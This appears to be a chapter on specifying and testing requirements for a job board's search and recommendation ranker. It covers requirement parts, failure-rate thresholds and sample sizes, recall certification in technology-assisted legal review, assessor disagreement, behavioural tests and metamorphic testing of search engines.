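A requirement that can fail has six parts. The *subject* is what the requirement is about, and the *condition* is what must be true of it. The *measure* turns the condition into something countable, and the *threshold* is the value the measure must reach. The *population* is the set of cases the measure covers. The *evidence* is the observation that settles whether the requirement holds, including who makes it and how. The owners will probably need several drafts to get all six parts right for "show relevant jobs".

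An engineer might begin with "The ranker shall use embeddings trained on job descriptions," which specifies a solution rather than a need. A tester can check this requirement by reading the code, but a ranker could meet it and still return forklift jobs for the query "night nurse." The requirement would also keep engineers from trying a better method.

Published requirements can also be met without achieving their goals. In *Twenty Software Requirement Patterns to Specify Recommender Systems That Users Will Trust*, Hoffmann, Söllner and Hoffmann (2012) derived twenty reusable templates from eight of the many factors that researchers had linked to trust, using three existing specifications where they could. Each template has a goal. The template "The recommender system shall provide setting options" is meant to make users feel able to adapt recommendations to their needs, but a single useless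 setting would satisfy it. Another template requires the system to show the date of its data so that users know a recommendation is up to date. A page of two-year-old postings would comply if each showed the correct date.

Hoffmann and his co-authors expect analysts to adapt the templates to each product. Their practice of writing the goal beside the function is worth copying because it lets a reader see when the function misses its purpose. One requirements analyst and four developers reviewed the templates for clarity and usefulness in development. The study did not test whether people trust the resulting systems more.

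The marketing department might propose "At least 40% of searches lead to a click." This requirement has a measure and a threshold, and a system can fail it, but clicks are only a proxy for what is needed. If the job board stopped showing salaries on the results page, visitors would have to open postings to see them, so clicks would rise even though everybody was worse off.

"The first ten results are relevant" is closer to what job seekers want, but two testers could disagree about whether a page passes. The owners have to replace "relevant" with a term that people can judge in the same way. They choose *suitable*, and define a posting as suitable for a search if the job is in the occupation the visitor asked for, is within 30 kilometres of the place they gave, and meets every other condition in the query. They also decide that a visitor should get at least one suitable posting among the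 first ten.

The next draft is "In 95% of searches, the first ten results include a suitable posting." It still doesn't define the population of searches to be counted. The engineers could test it on a few hundred neatly typed job titles and pass, while live visitors misspell words and type whole sentences. If the owners count every live search, the requirement may be impossible to meet. For example, if 8% of searches are for jobs that the board doesn't have, even a perfect ranker would succeed in only 92% of searches. The shortage of postings is a problem, but the sales team has to solve it.

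The final draft leaves those searches out:

| Part | Requirement R2 |
|---|---|
| Subject | The page of search results |
| Condition | At least one of the first ten results is suitable |
| Measure | The share of searches for which the condition is false |
| Threshold | At most 5% |
| Population | All searches by visitors in a calendar month for which the board holds a suitable posting |
| Evidence | Two assessors label a random sample of these searches, following written instructions |

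The evidence needs as much care as the threshold, because assessors cannot read all 200,000 postings to find out which searches have a suitable one and so belong to the population. They will have to rely on pooling, as TREC's assessors do, and judge only the top results from several search methods. If all the methods miss every suitable posting for a search, the assessors will wrongly drop that search from the count, and the measured failure rate will be too low. Recruiters who know the trade can reduce this error by looking for suitable postings by hand.

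The owners should also agree on what will count as evidence before they see any results. He and colleagues corrected an early version of their scoring that marked down short, profile-style entries, the kind their own agent returns. The correction may well have been right, but readers have more reason to trust a rule written before anyone knew which system it would favour.

Before accepting a draft, the owners can try to invent a bad ranker that would pass. For example, a ranker that always puts nine useless postings above a single suitable one would pass R2. The owners can tolerate this because R2 only sets a minimum, and they can still use nDCG to choose among the rankers that meet it.

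A colleague who did not write the draft can also check it against a short list of questions. He et al. screened 1,500 machine-written search requests for their tests using seven questions, which they matched to the qualities of a good requirement in engineering standards. Is the intention clear? Is there a feasible way to search for the answer? Is the request consistent? Can someone check every constraint? Is the scope neither too wide nor too narrow? Does the time period make sense? Do the people and organisations it names exist? The requirement "Show relevant jobs" fails at least the question about checking constraints.

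Three language models answered the questions and a fourth settled disagreements, because a single model was found to be too unreliable. This process accepted 1,007 of the 1,500 requests. For one type of request, one model gave an average quality score of 4.54 out of 5 and another gave 3.62, so a team that asks only one model to review its requirements may be measuring how leniently that model scores.

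### The job board's five requirements

Suppose the owners agree on these five requirements:

| Requirement | Evidence | Main domain assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **R1.** An expired posting is never shown. | Automated tests close a posting and reload the page, and a daily program checks the log of pages shown | Employers close postings when they fill the job |
| **R2.** In at most 5% of searches for which a suitable posting exists is none in the first ten. | Assessors label a sample of live searches | The assessors' idea of "suitable" matches the job seekers' |
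| **R3.** The limit in R2 holds in each of 20 occupational groups. | Assessors label a separate sample for each group | Staff can tell from a search which group it belongs to |
| **R4.** Changing only the applicant's first name leaves the recommendations unchanged. | A program compares the recommendations for pairs of profiles | The first name appears nowhere else in the profile |
| **R5.** A new model does not raise the rate of complaints about misleading postings by more than 0.02 percentage points. | A live experiment compares the new model with the current one | Visitors who feel misled are equally likely to complain in both groups |

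For R1, a posting expires when its employer closes it or its closing date passes, whichever happens first. The requirement covers recommendations as well as search results, and "never" means that no percentage of expired postings is acceptable. The domain assumption in the table matters only for the wider need, which is that nobody spends an evening applying for a job that is no longer available.

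The owners need R3 because the average in R2 can hide a failing trade, just as an average can hide a failing kind of query. Suppose welders make 2% of the searches and 60% of theirs fail, while 3.8% of everyone else's do. The overall failure rate is then

$$0.02 \times 60\% + 0.98 \times 3.8\% \approx 4.9\%$$

which meets R2. If every search belonged to one of the 20 groups, R2 would be redundant, because an average of rates that are all at most 5% is itself at most 5%. But a search such as "part-time, Leeds" belongs to no occupation, and only R2 covers it. R2 also needs far fewer labels, so the owners can check it more often.

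For R4, "unchanged" means the same postings in the same order. The tester has to run both profiles on the same copy of the postings, since a job that closes between the two runs would change the list for a reason unrelated to the name. R4 must also specify whether changing "only" the name means changing the name field or every place the name appears. If Maria becomes Martin but the email address still begins with "maria", the ranker may be able to use the old name, and the test would miss it. The engineers can satisfy R4 by removing names from the ranker's input, but a women's football club among the applicant's hobbies can also suggest gender. R4 therefore covers only part of the need for equal treatment, and the law may require more.

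R5 measures the share of visitors who report at least one posting as misleading during the experiment. The limit of 0.02 percentage points is two more such visitors in every 10,000. This makes the complaint rate a *guardrail metric*, which the team watches during a live experiment and which must not get worse by more than a stated margin. Like clicks, complaints are a proxy. The engineers could lower them by hiding the "report" button, so the button has to look the same in both groups.

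R5 is also the only one of the five that compares a model with its predecessor. Ten successive models could each add 0.02 points to the complaint rate and pass, but together they would add 20 complaining visitors in every 10,000. The owners can prevent this by also setting a ceiling on the complaint rate itself.

### Linking requirements to tests and failures

Engineers call the V-model's two-way link between requirements and tests *traceability*. The simplest way to maintain this link is a table with a row for each requirement and columns for the part of the system that delivers it, its test, and the test's latest result.

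*FINALLY* (Owie, 2026) gives a small, complete example. It describes a tool that recommends a set of datasets to researchers for testing other recommenders. Owie took the initial list of features from an entry in another project's issue tracker and revised it while building the tool and discussing versions with his supervisors. He ended up with seven core requirements, including that the user can choose the size of the set and name datasets it must contain. A table in the thesis links each requirement to a function of the tool and to a check.

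Owie then ran the tool 420 times in ten configurations. Every set had the right size, contained no duplicates, included the required datasets and obeyed the filters. An earlier evaluation had exposed numerical errors in one selection method, and he corrected them before repeating all 420 runs. For other requirements, including the export of results, the table lists only a general check that the workflow works.

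These checks verify how FINALLY behaves, but they do not assess its practical use, as Owie points out. No researchers tried the tool in the evaluation, and no experiment tested whether anyone learns more about the algorithms from the sets it labels diverse. Owie had some evidence of a problem, since an earlier analysis found that only 8 of 58 papers at a 2024 conference explained why their datasets were suitable. But researchers who don't explain their choice of data may not want a tool that chooses for them. The job board could likewise pass all five tests while job seekers leave for a competitor, for instance because applying takes too long.

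When a test fails, its links should also help engineers find the cause. He and colleagues divide their agent's failures by stage into retrieval failures, where the search did not find the right people, and verification failures, where the agent returned people whose suitability it could not support with evidence. Engineers need to know which kind occurred before choosing what to work on next, because rewriting the search will not supply missing evidence.

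The job board can do something similar for R2 if it saves the 500 candidates that the retrieval stage passes on for scoring. Suppose assessors label 1,000 searches for which a suitable posting exists, and 80 of them have none in the first ten results. In 55 of the 80, no suitable posting was among the 500 candidates. In the other 25, one was there but ranked below tenth. Even a perfect scoring model would leave 55 failures in 1,000, or 5.5%, which is over the limit, so the engineers have to improve retrieval.

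The table should also have a column for domain assumptions, because the cause is sometimes outside the software, for example when employers forget to close their postings.

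## Setting thresholds and testing them on samples

R2 allows 5% of searches to fail, and R3 applies the same limit to each occupational group. The owners still have to justify that figure and work out how many searches the assessors must label before anyone can claim that a ranker meets it. The average scores that the engineers already compute can't show whether a ranker meets the limit, because its average can rise while it fails more people.

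### Averages and floors

Suppose engineers test two rankers on the same 100 queries. Ranker A has an nDCG of 0.80 on 88 queries and 0.05 on the other 12, so its mean is 0.71. Ranker B has 0.70 on 97 queries and 0.05 on the other 3, so its mean is 0.68. A is better by the usual comparison of means. But if the owners require, for example, that at most 5% of queries score below 0.2, A fails with 12% and B passes with 3%. No threshold on the mean could pass B and fail A, because A's mean is higher.

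Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, argues that choosing between such measures is an ethical decision. Anyone who ranks systems by their mean score assumes that a gain for a well-served user makes up for an equal loss to a badly served one. Librarians' codes of ethics, by contrast, often include a commitment to equal access. Diaz cites the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who did not know which position they would end up in would choose the arrangement whose worst position was better than the worst position in any other. For a search engine, that means preferring the system that does best on its worst query.

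Nearly every system fails completely on something. Of the systems submitted to a 2021 TREC passage-ranking task, 83% tied on their worst query. Diaz therefore recommends *leximin*, a rule from the economist Amartya Sen. It compares two systems on their worst results, then on their second worst if those tie, and so on. Rankers A and B tie at 0.05 on their three worst queries. On the fourth worst, A has 0.05 and B has 0.70, so B wins.

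Diaz used leximin to reorder the systems from 24 TREC tracks and three recommendation tasks. For most of the search tracks, the leximin order differed considerably from the order by mean. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones, was generally between 0.2 and 0.6. One system fell from 6th place to 36th, and another rose from 31st to 9th. The two orders were closer for the recommenders, with τ from 0.68 to 0.91. The choice of measure can therefore matter a great deal, but these results do not establish which measure a job board should choose. Diaz accepts that the mean may suit a company that aims for engagement or revenue.

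The mean also has the advantage that a random sample gives a fair estimate of it. The worst query in a sample of 1,000 will usually be worse than the worst in a sample of 50, and it may be one that no ranker could answer. Leximin can therefore put systems in order, but it doesn't give the owners a value to use as a threshold.

R2 avoids most of this conflict because each search either passes or fails. Diaz points out that leximin and the mean always give the same ranking when results can take only two values. The owners can therefore count failures and use ordinary statistics, and the ethical choice becomes how to define a failure. R3 brings back Rawls's concern for groups by limiting the failure rate in the worst-served trade.

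### Where the figure comes from

The owners could start by estimating the harm a failure does. If 5% of the board's 100,000 daily searches fail and, judging from the logs, one visitor in ten gives up after a failed search, the board loses up to 500 visitors a day. Lowering the failure rate to 4% would keep up to 100 of them, which the owners can compare with the cost of the engineering work. Each failure to meet R1 does more harm, since it can waste an applicant's evening.

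Thresholds can also come from human performance, as in Berry's proposal to judge a tool by what experts achieve, but experts can miss things too. In *Requirements for Tools for Hairy Requirements or Software Engineering Tasks*, Berry describes a program for picking out the main concepts in a long document. Its developer spent eight hours using it on an industrial document and found everything that three experts had found in a month, and more, but nobody could say how much both had missed.

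The owners can also measure the system they are replacing by having assessors label the same searches for the current ranker. If it fails on 7% of them, visitors would notice a new ranker that fails on 10%. The current failure rate is therefore a sensible minimum standard for the new ranker, though using it also means accepting the old ranker's faults.

Both sources show the performance achieved so far, which may be less than job seekers need. Reed and Fenwick (2010), in *A consistent multi-user, multi-goal framework for assessing system performance*, object to military sonar assessment schemes that rate a system as fully effective once it reaches the theoretical best performance, even if that falls well short of what the user asked for. The job board should therefore record both the performance achieved so far and the performance job seekers need, so that nobody later assumes a ranker is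 good enough because it matches the old one.

Reed and Fenwick also object to hard thresholds. A tracking system with a position error of 1.99 km passes, while one with 2.01 km fails, though no sailor could tell the difference. They replace the threshold with a *user function* $f$, which runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully acceptable). If outcome $i$ occurs with probability $P_i$, the system's effectiveness is

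$$M = \sum_i f_i P_i$$

The job board's definition of "suitable" has a hard edge of this kind, since it accepts a job 29.9 km away and rejects one at 30.1 km. A user function that falls linearly from 1 at 20 km to 0 at 40 km would give the two jobs 0.505 and 0.495. This describes commuting better, but $M$ is again an average, so it can hide the same failures as mean nDCG. Someone still has to decide what value of $M$ is enough. The owners can use graded labels to compare rankers and keep a hard limit for acceptance, preferably at a distance with few jobs near it.

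### Misses and false alarms

Some of the board's thresholds involve a trade-off between two kinds of error. Say visitors have reported 10,000 postings as misleading, and 2,000 of them really are. A tool could flag the likely ones for staff to read. Its *recall* is the share of the 2,000 that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged postings that are misleading. Engineers often combine the two into one score,

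$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \times R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall and $\beta$ says how much more recall matters. With $\beta = 1$, they count equally.

Berry argues that $\beta$ should reflect human time. If finding a missed item by hand takes $n$ times as long as rejecting a false alarm, then $\beta$ should be $n$. Berry (2026), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, suggests estimating it as $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of relevant items in the input. Here $\lambda$ is 20%, so staff working without a tool read five postings for each misleading one they find, and $\beta$ is 5. The choice reverses the order of two invented tools:

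| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Postings for staff to read | 6,333 | 1,333 |
| Misleading postings missed | 100 | 800 |
| $F_1$ | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| $F_5$ | 0.88 | 0.61 |

Berry now doubts that the formula should square $\beta$, because squaring gives recall too much weight. The ranking of these tools reverses when $\beta$ reaches about 1.9 with the square and about 3.6 without it. When $\beta$ is 5, X scores higher either way, but its lead is 0.27 with the square and 0.06 without it.

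A high $F_5$ does not mean that staff will be happy with tool X, which leaves them 63% of the pile to read. Berry therefore recommends looking at the length of the list directly. As a share of the input, it is

$$s = \lambda \times \frac{R}{P}$$

If only 1% of the reported postings were misleading, staff using the same tool would have to read just 3.2% of them. The owners can also use the formula to set a precision threshold based on how much staff are willing to read. If staff will read at most 40% of the reported postings and the tool's recall is 0.95, its precision must be at least $0.2 \times 0.95 / 0.4$, or about 0.48.

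Teams should test the tool together with the staff who check its output. In *Evaluation of Tools for Hairy RE Tasks*, Berry (2022) accepts low precision only if people who check the tool's output achieve higher recall than people working by hand, and do so in less time. The tool's own score may not predict these results. In one comparison that Berry cites, analysts who checked the output of the poorer of two tools worked more carefully and achieved higher recall overall.

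Berry excludes search engines from the argument because false alarms drive their customers away. A nurse, for example, will not read 6,333 vacancies to avoid missing one. But the argument applies to the job board's retrieval stage, where a model checks the results in a fraction of a second. The owners could reasonably require high recall there and leave precision to the later stages.

### How many searches to label

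For R2, suppose the assessors label $n$ searches, drawn at random from the population that the requirement names, and find no failures. If the ranker's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The owners want this chance to be at most 5% for any ranker that breaks the limit, which gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With a limit of 5%, the right side is 58.4, so the assessors need 59 searches. With a limit of 1%, they need 299. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answers.

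The resulting "95% confidence" means that a ranker that fails more than 5% of searches will pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that a ranker that has passed actually complies may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good the engineers' candidates usually are. No sample can verify the word "never" in R1. About three million pages without an expired posting would show only that the rate is below one in a million, so the evidence for R1 does not rest on a sample.

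The test also makes the opposite mistake, and makes it often. A ranker that fails 4% of searches meets R2, but its chance of getting through 59 searches without a failure is $0.96^{59}$, or 9%. Even a ranker that fails only 1% of searches will pass little more than half the time. The assessors can reduce this error by labelling more searches and allowing a few failures. Each test in the following table still stops a ranker that breaks the limit at least 95% of the time:

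| Searches labelled | Failures allowed | Passes if true rate is 4% | Passes if 2% | Passes if 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 9% | 30% | 55% |
| 181 | 4 | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| 336 | 10 | 21% | 92% | over 99% |

Verifying a ranker close to the limit takes many labeled searches. Assessors would have to label about 2,700 to give the 4% ranker an 80% chance of passing. The engineers are usually better off aiming for 2%, and the owners should tell them so when setting the limit at 5%.

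All these tests require evidence that the ranker meets the limit. The owners could instead reject a ranker only when the sample shows, with 95% confidence, that it fails more than 5% of searches. With 59 searches, rejection would then take seven failures, and a ranker that fails 10% of all searches would pass 62% of the time. Because both rules use a 5% limit and 95% confidence, R2 must also specify the sample size and the number of failures allowed.

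R3 needs separate samples, because only about seven of 336 random searches would come from welders. If the owners release a ranker only when all 20 groups pass, 59 clean searches per group are enough for that decision. A single group over the limit blocks the release, and it has at most a 5% chance of slipping through. But the owners may also want to use the results separately, for instance to tell the engineers that nursing is fine and welding needs work. If all 20 groups were just over the limit, the chance that at least one would pass is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5%, they can divide the 5% by the number of groups:

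$$n \geq \frac{\ln(0.05/20)}{\ln 0.95} = 116.8$$

That means 117 searches per group and 2,340 altogether. Few rankers will get through that many without a failure, and even one that fails only one search in a thousand has just a 10% chance. The owners will have to either label more searches and allow some failures, combine small trades, or accept a looser limit for groups than for the board as a whole. With a limit of 10% per group, the same formula gives 57 searches per group.

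These calculations assume one attempt, but when a ranker fails, the engineers will change it and try again. If their changes achieve nothing and the failure rate stays at 5%, each fresh sample of 59 searches gives the ranker a 5% chance of passing, and ten attempts give it a 40% chance of passing at least once. Reusing the same sample is worse, because the engineers can fix those 59 searches without improving the rest of the board.

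### Certifying recall in legal document review

Lawyers have more experience than most people in testing a search against an agreed target. In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over its relevant documents, which may be scattered among millions of others. In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers label some documents, a model learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the lawyers review the ranking from the top while the model keeps learning. According to Grossman and Cormack, courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have approved the practice. The parties commonly set a recall target, such as finding 80% of the relevant documents, and a party that misses it can be sanctioned.

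The lawyers need to know when they can stop reading. Some stop after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row, but *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports that this often misses the widely used target of 95%. Others take a random sample of the unread documents and stop if none is relevant; otherwise they read on and sample again later. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that this has the same flaw as the engineers' repeated attempts, since the lawyers are most likely to stop when a lucky sample makes the review look better than it is.

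The bias also occurs when lawyers use a single sample and check it after every batch. Suppose they label ten relevant documents in advance and stop as soon as the review finds five of them, believing they have reached 50% recall. In a large collection, their recall at that point averages only 45%.

Lewis and his co-authors remove the bias by fixing the stopping point in advance. Before the review, separate reviewers label a random sample of the collection, which contains $r$ relevant documents. The main team then works through the collection in any order it likes and stops when it has come across $j$ of those $r$. For a recall target $t$, $j$ is the smallest number for which

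$$\sum_{k=0}^{j-1}\binom{r}{k}t^k(1-t)^{r-k} \geq 0.95$$

The sum is the chance that fewer than $j$ of the sample documents turn up before recall reaches $t$. If that chance is at least 95%, a team that waits for the $j$th sample document has reached its target with 95% confidence. Nothing during the review can change $j$, so checking often doesn't lower that confidence.

For a target of 80%, the sample needs at least 14 relevant documents, and if it has exactly 14, the team must find them all. The calculation is the same as the one that gave 59 searches for R2, but with a permitted miss rate of 20% instead of 5%. In larger samples, the team can stop after finding 45 of 50 relevant documents, or 380 of 457.

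The larger samples often require less reading in total. With a sample of only 14 documents, a single one that the model ranks very low can keep the team reading almost to the end of the collection. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 160,000 news stories, drawing 100 different samples of each size. For one difficult topic, the worst sample of 14 required 152,324 document readings. For another topic, the worst case with 14 required 14 times as many readings as the worst case with 30. They also warn that when a team has to find every sample document, a single labelling error can determine the result. R2's 59-search test has the same weakness, because one mislabelled search would block a good ranker.

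*Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) later compared this rule with a new method. The rule was more reliable but made reviewers read more. Its reliability dropped substantially when the target was 100% recall, although it came close to that target. Researchers are still looking for rules that require less reading, as Fletcher and Stevenson do in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026).

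Lawyers don't even agree on how to calculate recall. In the "countdown" method, they estimate the total number of relevant documents from an early sample, then divide the number they find by that estimate. If the sample suggests 1,000 and they find 1,200, the calculated recall is 120%. Lewis, Gray and colleagues (2023) relate such impossible results to conflicting assumptions about what counts as a prediction in these reviews. *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools* notes that in January 2021 no organisation certified either the tools or the methods for checking them.

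### Biased samples and disagreeing judges

The statistics of Lewis and colleagues assume that the labels on the sample are correct, which critics of recall targets doubt is possible. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues studied document review in a lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurance company. The lawsuit involved over 300 million documents, and the reviewers were barristers experienced in such work, who worked in pairs from the same briefing. When both members of a pair read a document, they agreed between 56% and 97% of the time, depending on the topic.

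Some reviewers' judgments also drifted over time. In one group of four, a reviewer was still marking 97% of his 39th batch as relevant when two colleagues had fallen to 15% and 3% and the third had finished. All four were drawing on the same ranked supply of documents, which was running out of relevant ones. Harbison and colleagues found that such reviewers had gradually formed a different idea of relevance, although the correct definition was in their briefing notes, and that they were often not strictly wrong.

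Incentives can distort labels too. When lawyers sample the unread documents at the end of a review, every relevant one they find lowers their recall. Harbison and colleagues argue that lawyers therefore apply a stricter standard to this sample than they did during the review, knowingly or not, and so overstate recall. They conclude that recall alone should not be an absolute standard for acceptance. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, similarly consider a recall estimate valid only if the judgments are independent of the process under evaluation, and they consider such estimates most useful for comparing methods.

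Disagreement between assessors seems to affect comparisons between systems less than it affects absolute scores. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, found no signs that chance, biased selection or conflicting judgments could have changed the order of the systems in a 2016 TREC evaluation. A strict assessor lowers every system's score, often by a similar amount, so the best system still scores highest. A requirement such as R2 sets a fixed threshold, so assessors' errors can change whether a system passes. If assessors overlook 40% of the failures, a ranker with a true failure rate of 8% appears to have a rate of 4.8% and passes.

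This is a serious objection to R2, but it applies to any claim that a ranker is good enough, including an informal one. The owners can reduce the problem. Harbison and colleagues describe people judging against a phrase as vague as "relating to any matter in question", whereas the job board has a written definition of "suitable". The assessors should not know which ranker produced a page or whether a release depends on it. The owners could arrange this by mixing pages from the old and new rankers with some that the assessors labelled months ago. Having the assessors label those older pages again would also reveal drift.

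The owners also have to draw the sample from the log of searches rather than the list of distinct queries, where a misspelling that one person typed counts as much as "nurse", which thousands typed. The formulas above assume independent cases, but a visitor who repeats a failed search eight times contributes eight failures that are really one. Taking at most one search per visitor solves this, but R2 would then have to count visitors instead of searches. The sample should also cover the whole month, since people who search at three in the morning may want different jobs.

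Simple percentages of agreement can mislead when failures are rare. Two assessors who each mark a random 5% of pages as failures, without reading them, will agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of the pages. The owners should therefore check how often the second assessor confirms a failure that the first has marked. In this example, that figure would be only 5%. It also helps to record who judged what. In a talk summarised by Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education*, Gianluca Demartini gave examples of judgments that varied with the assessor's political background, and recommended storing information about assessors with the labels. At the job board, former recruiters and former job seekers may well have different ideas of what is suitable. (A language model used as a judge needs the same checks.)

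The assessors will still disagree about some searches, and the owners can check whether this affects the verdict by counting the failures in two ways. Suppose the assessors label 336 searches, of which R2 allows ten to fail. Both assessors mark the same six as failures, and only one assessor marks another nine. The ranker passes with six failures if both marks are required, but does not pass if one mark is enough, because there are then 15. The owners should then read the nine disputed searches before they order more labels. If most of those searches returned part-time jobs to people who did not say how many hours they wanted, the assessors are disagreeing about a case that the definition of "suitable" does not cover. The owners have to settle that case in the requirement, and the assessors can then relabel the nine searches.

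## Testing single behaviours when no correct ranking is known

Assessors can label a search as a failure under R2, but they have nothing to label under R4. Nobody knows which ten jobs the board should recommend to Maria, a nurse. R4 requires only that Martin, whose profile is identical to hers except for the first name, should see the same ten.

An *oracle* is whatever testers use to decide whether an output is correct. The *oracle problem* arises when there is no oracle or it is impractical to use one. *Automated functional testing of online search services* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) explains that in web search, nobody can read the whole web to find the pages an engine missed, and assessors disagree about the pages it returned. Rankings make the problem worse because many different outputs are acceptable. With 500 candidates, the job board could fill a first page of ten in about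 $9 \times 10^{26}$ ways, and many of those pages would suit a nurse equally well.

Testers can still check parts of a ranker's behaviour. They can test one named behaviour on inputs chosen for it, compare the outputs for two related inputs, or compare the scores of two listings for the same query.

### Behavioural tests

*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul et al., 2025) describes three types of behavioural test from CheckList, a framework for testing language models. A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with an obvious answer. On the job board, for example, a search for the exact title of an open job should find that job. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the results, such as a new first name. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "part-time" to a query should not reduce the number of part-time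 jobs on the page.

Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues adapted the idea to recommenders in RecList, a software package described in *Beyond NDCG* (2022). Engineers first name the task, because different tasks need different tests. Someone looking at one pair of running shoes may want to see another, and either pair can replace the other. Someone with a television in the basket may want a cable, but few people who buy a cable want a television. A test can check for this asymmetry by comparing the prices of the recommended products with the price of the one in the basket.

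The engineers then connect the recommender to RecList, along with a dataset that includes facts such as price, brand and category. RecList collects the recommender's predictions for the test cases, joins them with those facts and computes the quantity each test defines. It needs only the predictions from the recommender, so it also works on commercial services whose code the tester can't see.

Chia and colleagues tried this on data from an online sportswear shop, where the task was to recommend products to go with those in a shopper's basket. They compared Google's recommendation service, a commercial service they do not name, and a recommender based on prod2vec, which learns product embeddings from shopping sessions.

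| | prod2vec | Google | Unnamed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct product among the first ten | 19.7% | 19.9% | 9.4% |
| Average distance in the shop's category tree between the input product and the recommended one | 1.13 | 1.59 | 1.91 |

Prod2vec and Google are practically tied on the usual measure in the first row. But prod2vec did 40% better on rarely viewed products, and Google did 200% better on the most viewed ones. Prod2vec also did particularly well on Asics, which made up for slightly worse results on Nike. Those Nike results would matter to a shop about to start a Nike campaign.

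Prod2vec's wrong recommendations were often more products from the same category, while Google's had more of the variety that the task calls for. A hit rate treats all misses alike, even though a nurse will mind being shown a care assistant's job less than a forklift driver's.

Chia and colleagues did not mean to rank the three systems, and they say that legal and financial limits ruled out a perfect comparison. The second row of the table also shows why nobody should read a behavioural measure alone. Chia and colleagues treat a longer distance as a sign of variety, which suits this task, but the unnamed service has the longest distance and the fewest correct products. A recommender that picked products at random would probably have an even longer distance.

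RecList reports quantities, and its users have to decide which values are acceptable. The job board's owners could require that at most 1% of first-page results for nursing queries come from outside health care.

### Combining tests into one score

To pick a single winner, the organisers of a contest have to combine the results of its tests. *EvalRS* (Tagliabue, Attanasio and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules of a contest to recommend songs to nearly 120,000 users of the music site Last.fm. The organisers hide one song from each test user's history, and the recommender has to predict it. Two tests use standard accuracy measures. Five more compare results between groups, for example by the user's country or the artist's popularity. The last two measure how far wrong predictions are from the hidden song and how varied the recommendations are.

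For the group tests, let $m$ be the share of all predictions that miss the hidden song, and $m_i$ the share in group $i$ of $n$. The score is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|m_i-m|$$

so the best possible score is 0, when every group has the same miss rate. In the first phase of the contest, the organisers average all the test scores and learn how difficult each test is. In the second, which decides the prizes, they weight the tests, giving less importance to the easy ones.

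The weights can change which entry wins, sometimes for the worse. An invented example has two entries, equal numbers of women and men, and only two tests. As in EvalRS, the gender test compares the miss rate for women with the overall miss rate.

| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, women | 80% | 81% |
| Miss rate, men | 60% | 79% |
| Hit rate, everyone | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gender score | −0.10 | −0.01 |
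| Plain average of the two scores | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| Average with the gender score counted twice | 0.033 | 0.060 |

Doubling the weight puts B first, even though B serves both women and men worse than A does. R3 avoids this problem because it limits the failure rate within each group instead of the difference between groups. The job board doesn't need a total score, because a ranker that violates R4 fails that requirement no matter how well it does on R2.

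### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic relations, which are rules for how the outputs for related inputs should compare, also apply outside search. Xiang (2015), in *On automatic testing of web search engines*, gives the example of a program that computes sines. Suppose it gives 0.824 for 55.5 degrees and 0.818 for 415.5 degrees. The two angles differ by a full turn, so their sines must be equal. A tester can therefore tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the sine of either angle.

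Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give the formal definition. Let $f: X \to Y$ be the function that the system is meant to compute. A metamorphic relation is a set

$$R \subset X^n \times Y^n, \qquad n \geq 2$$

and the system satisfies it for inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ if the inputs and their outputs together belong to $R$. The tester chooses the first few inputs, called source inputs, and constructs the rest, called follow-up inputs, from them. For the rule that widening a search cannot reduce the number of matching jobs, the source input might be "nurse, within 10 km" and the follow-up input "nurse, within 20 km". The relation holds if the second count is at least as large as the first.

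Zhou and his co-authors applied such rules to Google, Yahoo! and Live Search (Microsoft's engine at the time). In one case, Google reported about 59 results for "leakless dearer" and about 169 for "leakless dearer negative". Every page that contains all three words also contains the first two, so the second count should not be larger.

Zhou and colleagues looked for other explanations before calling this a fault. They checked the search syntax in Google's help pages and repeated the searches immediately. First-page counts are often estimates, so they also went to the last page of results, where the totals were 58 and 165. Of the 165 pages, 119 were missing from the shorter list.

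They then ran 200 tests for each engine, rule and kind of query, using dictionary words, random strings and popular searches. The rule that an extra word cannot add results failed in at most 1.5% of tests. The rule that "A or B" cannot return fewer pages than A failed in up to 15%. The rule that excluding a word cannot add results had the highest failure rates, at 0.5% to 6% of tests for Yahoo!, 4.5% to 15.5% for Google and 14% to 37.5% for Live Search, depending on the kind of query. In three months of AOL search logs, 42% of users had made searches related in this way, such as a search for A followed by one for A and B.

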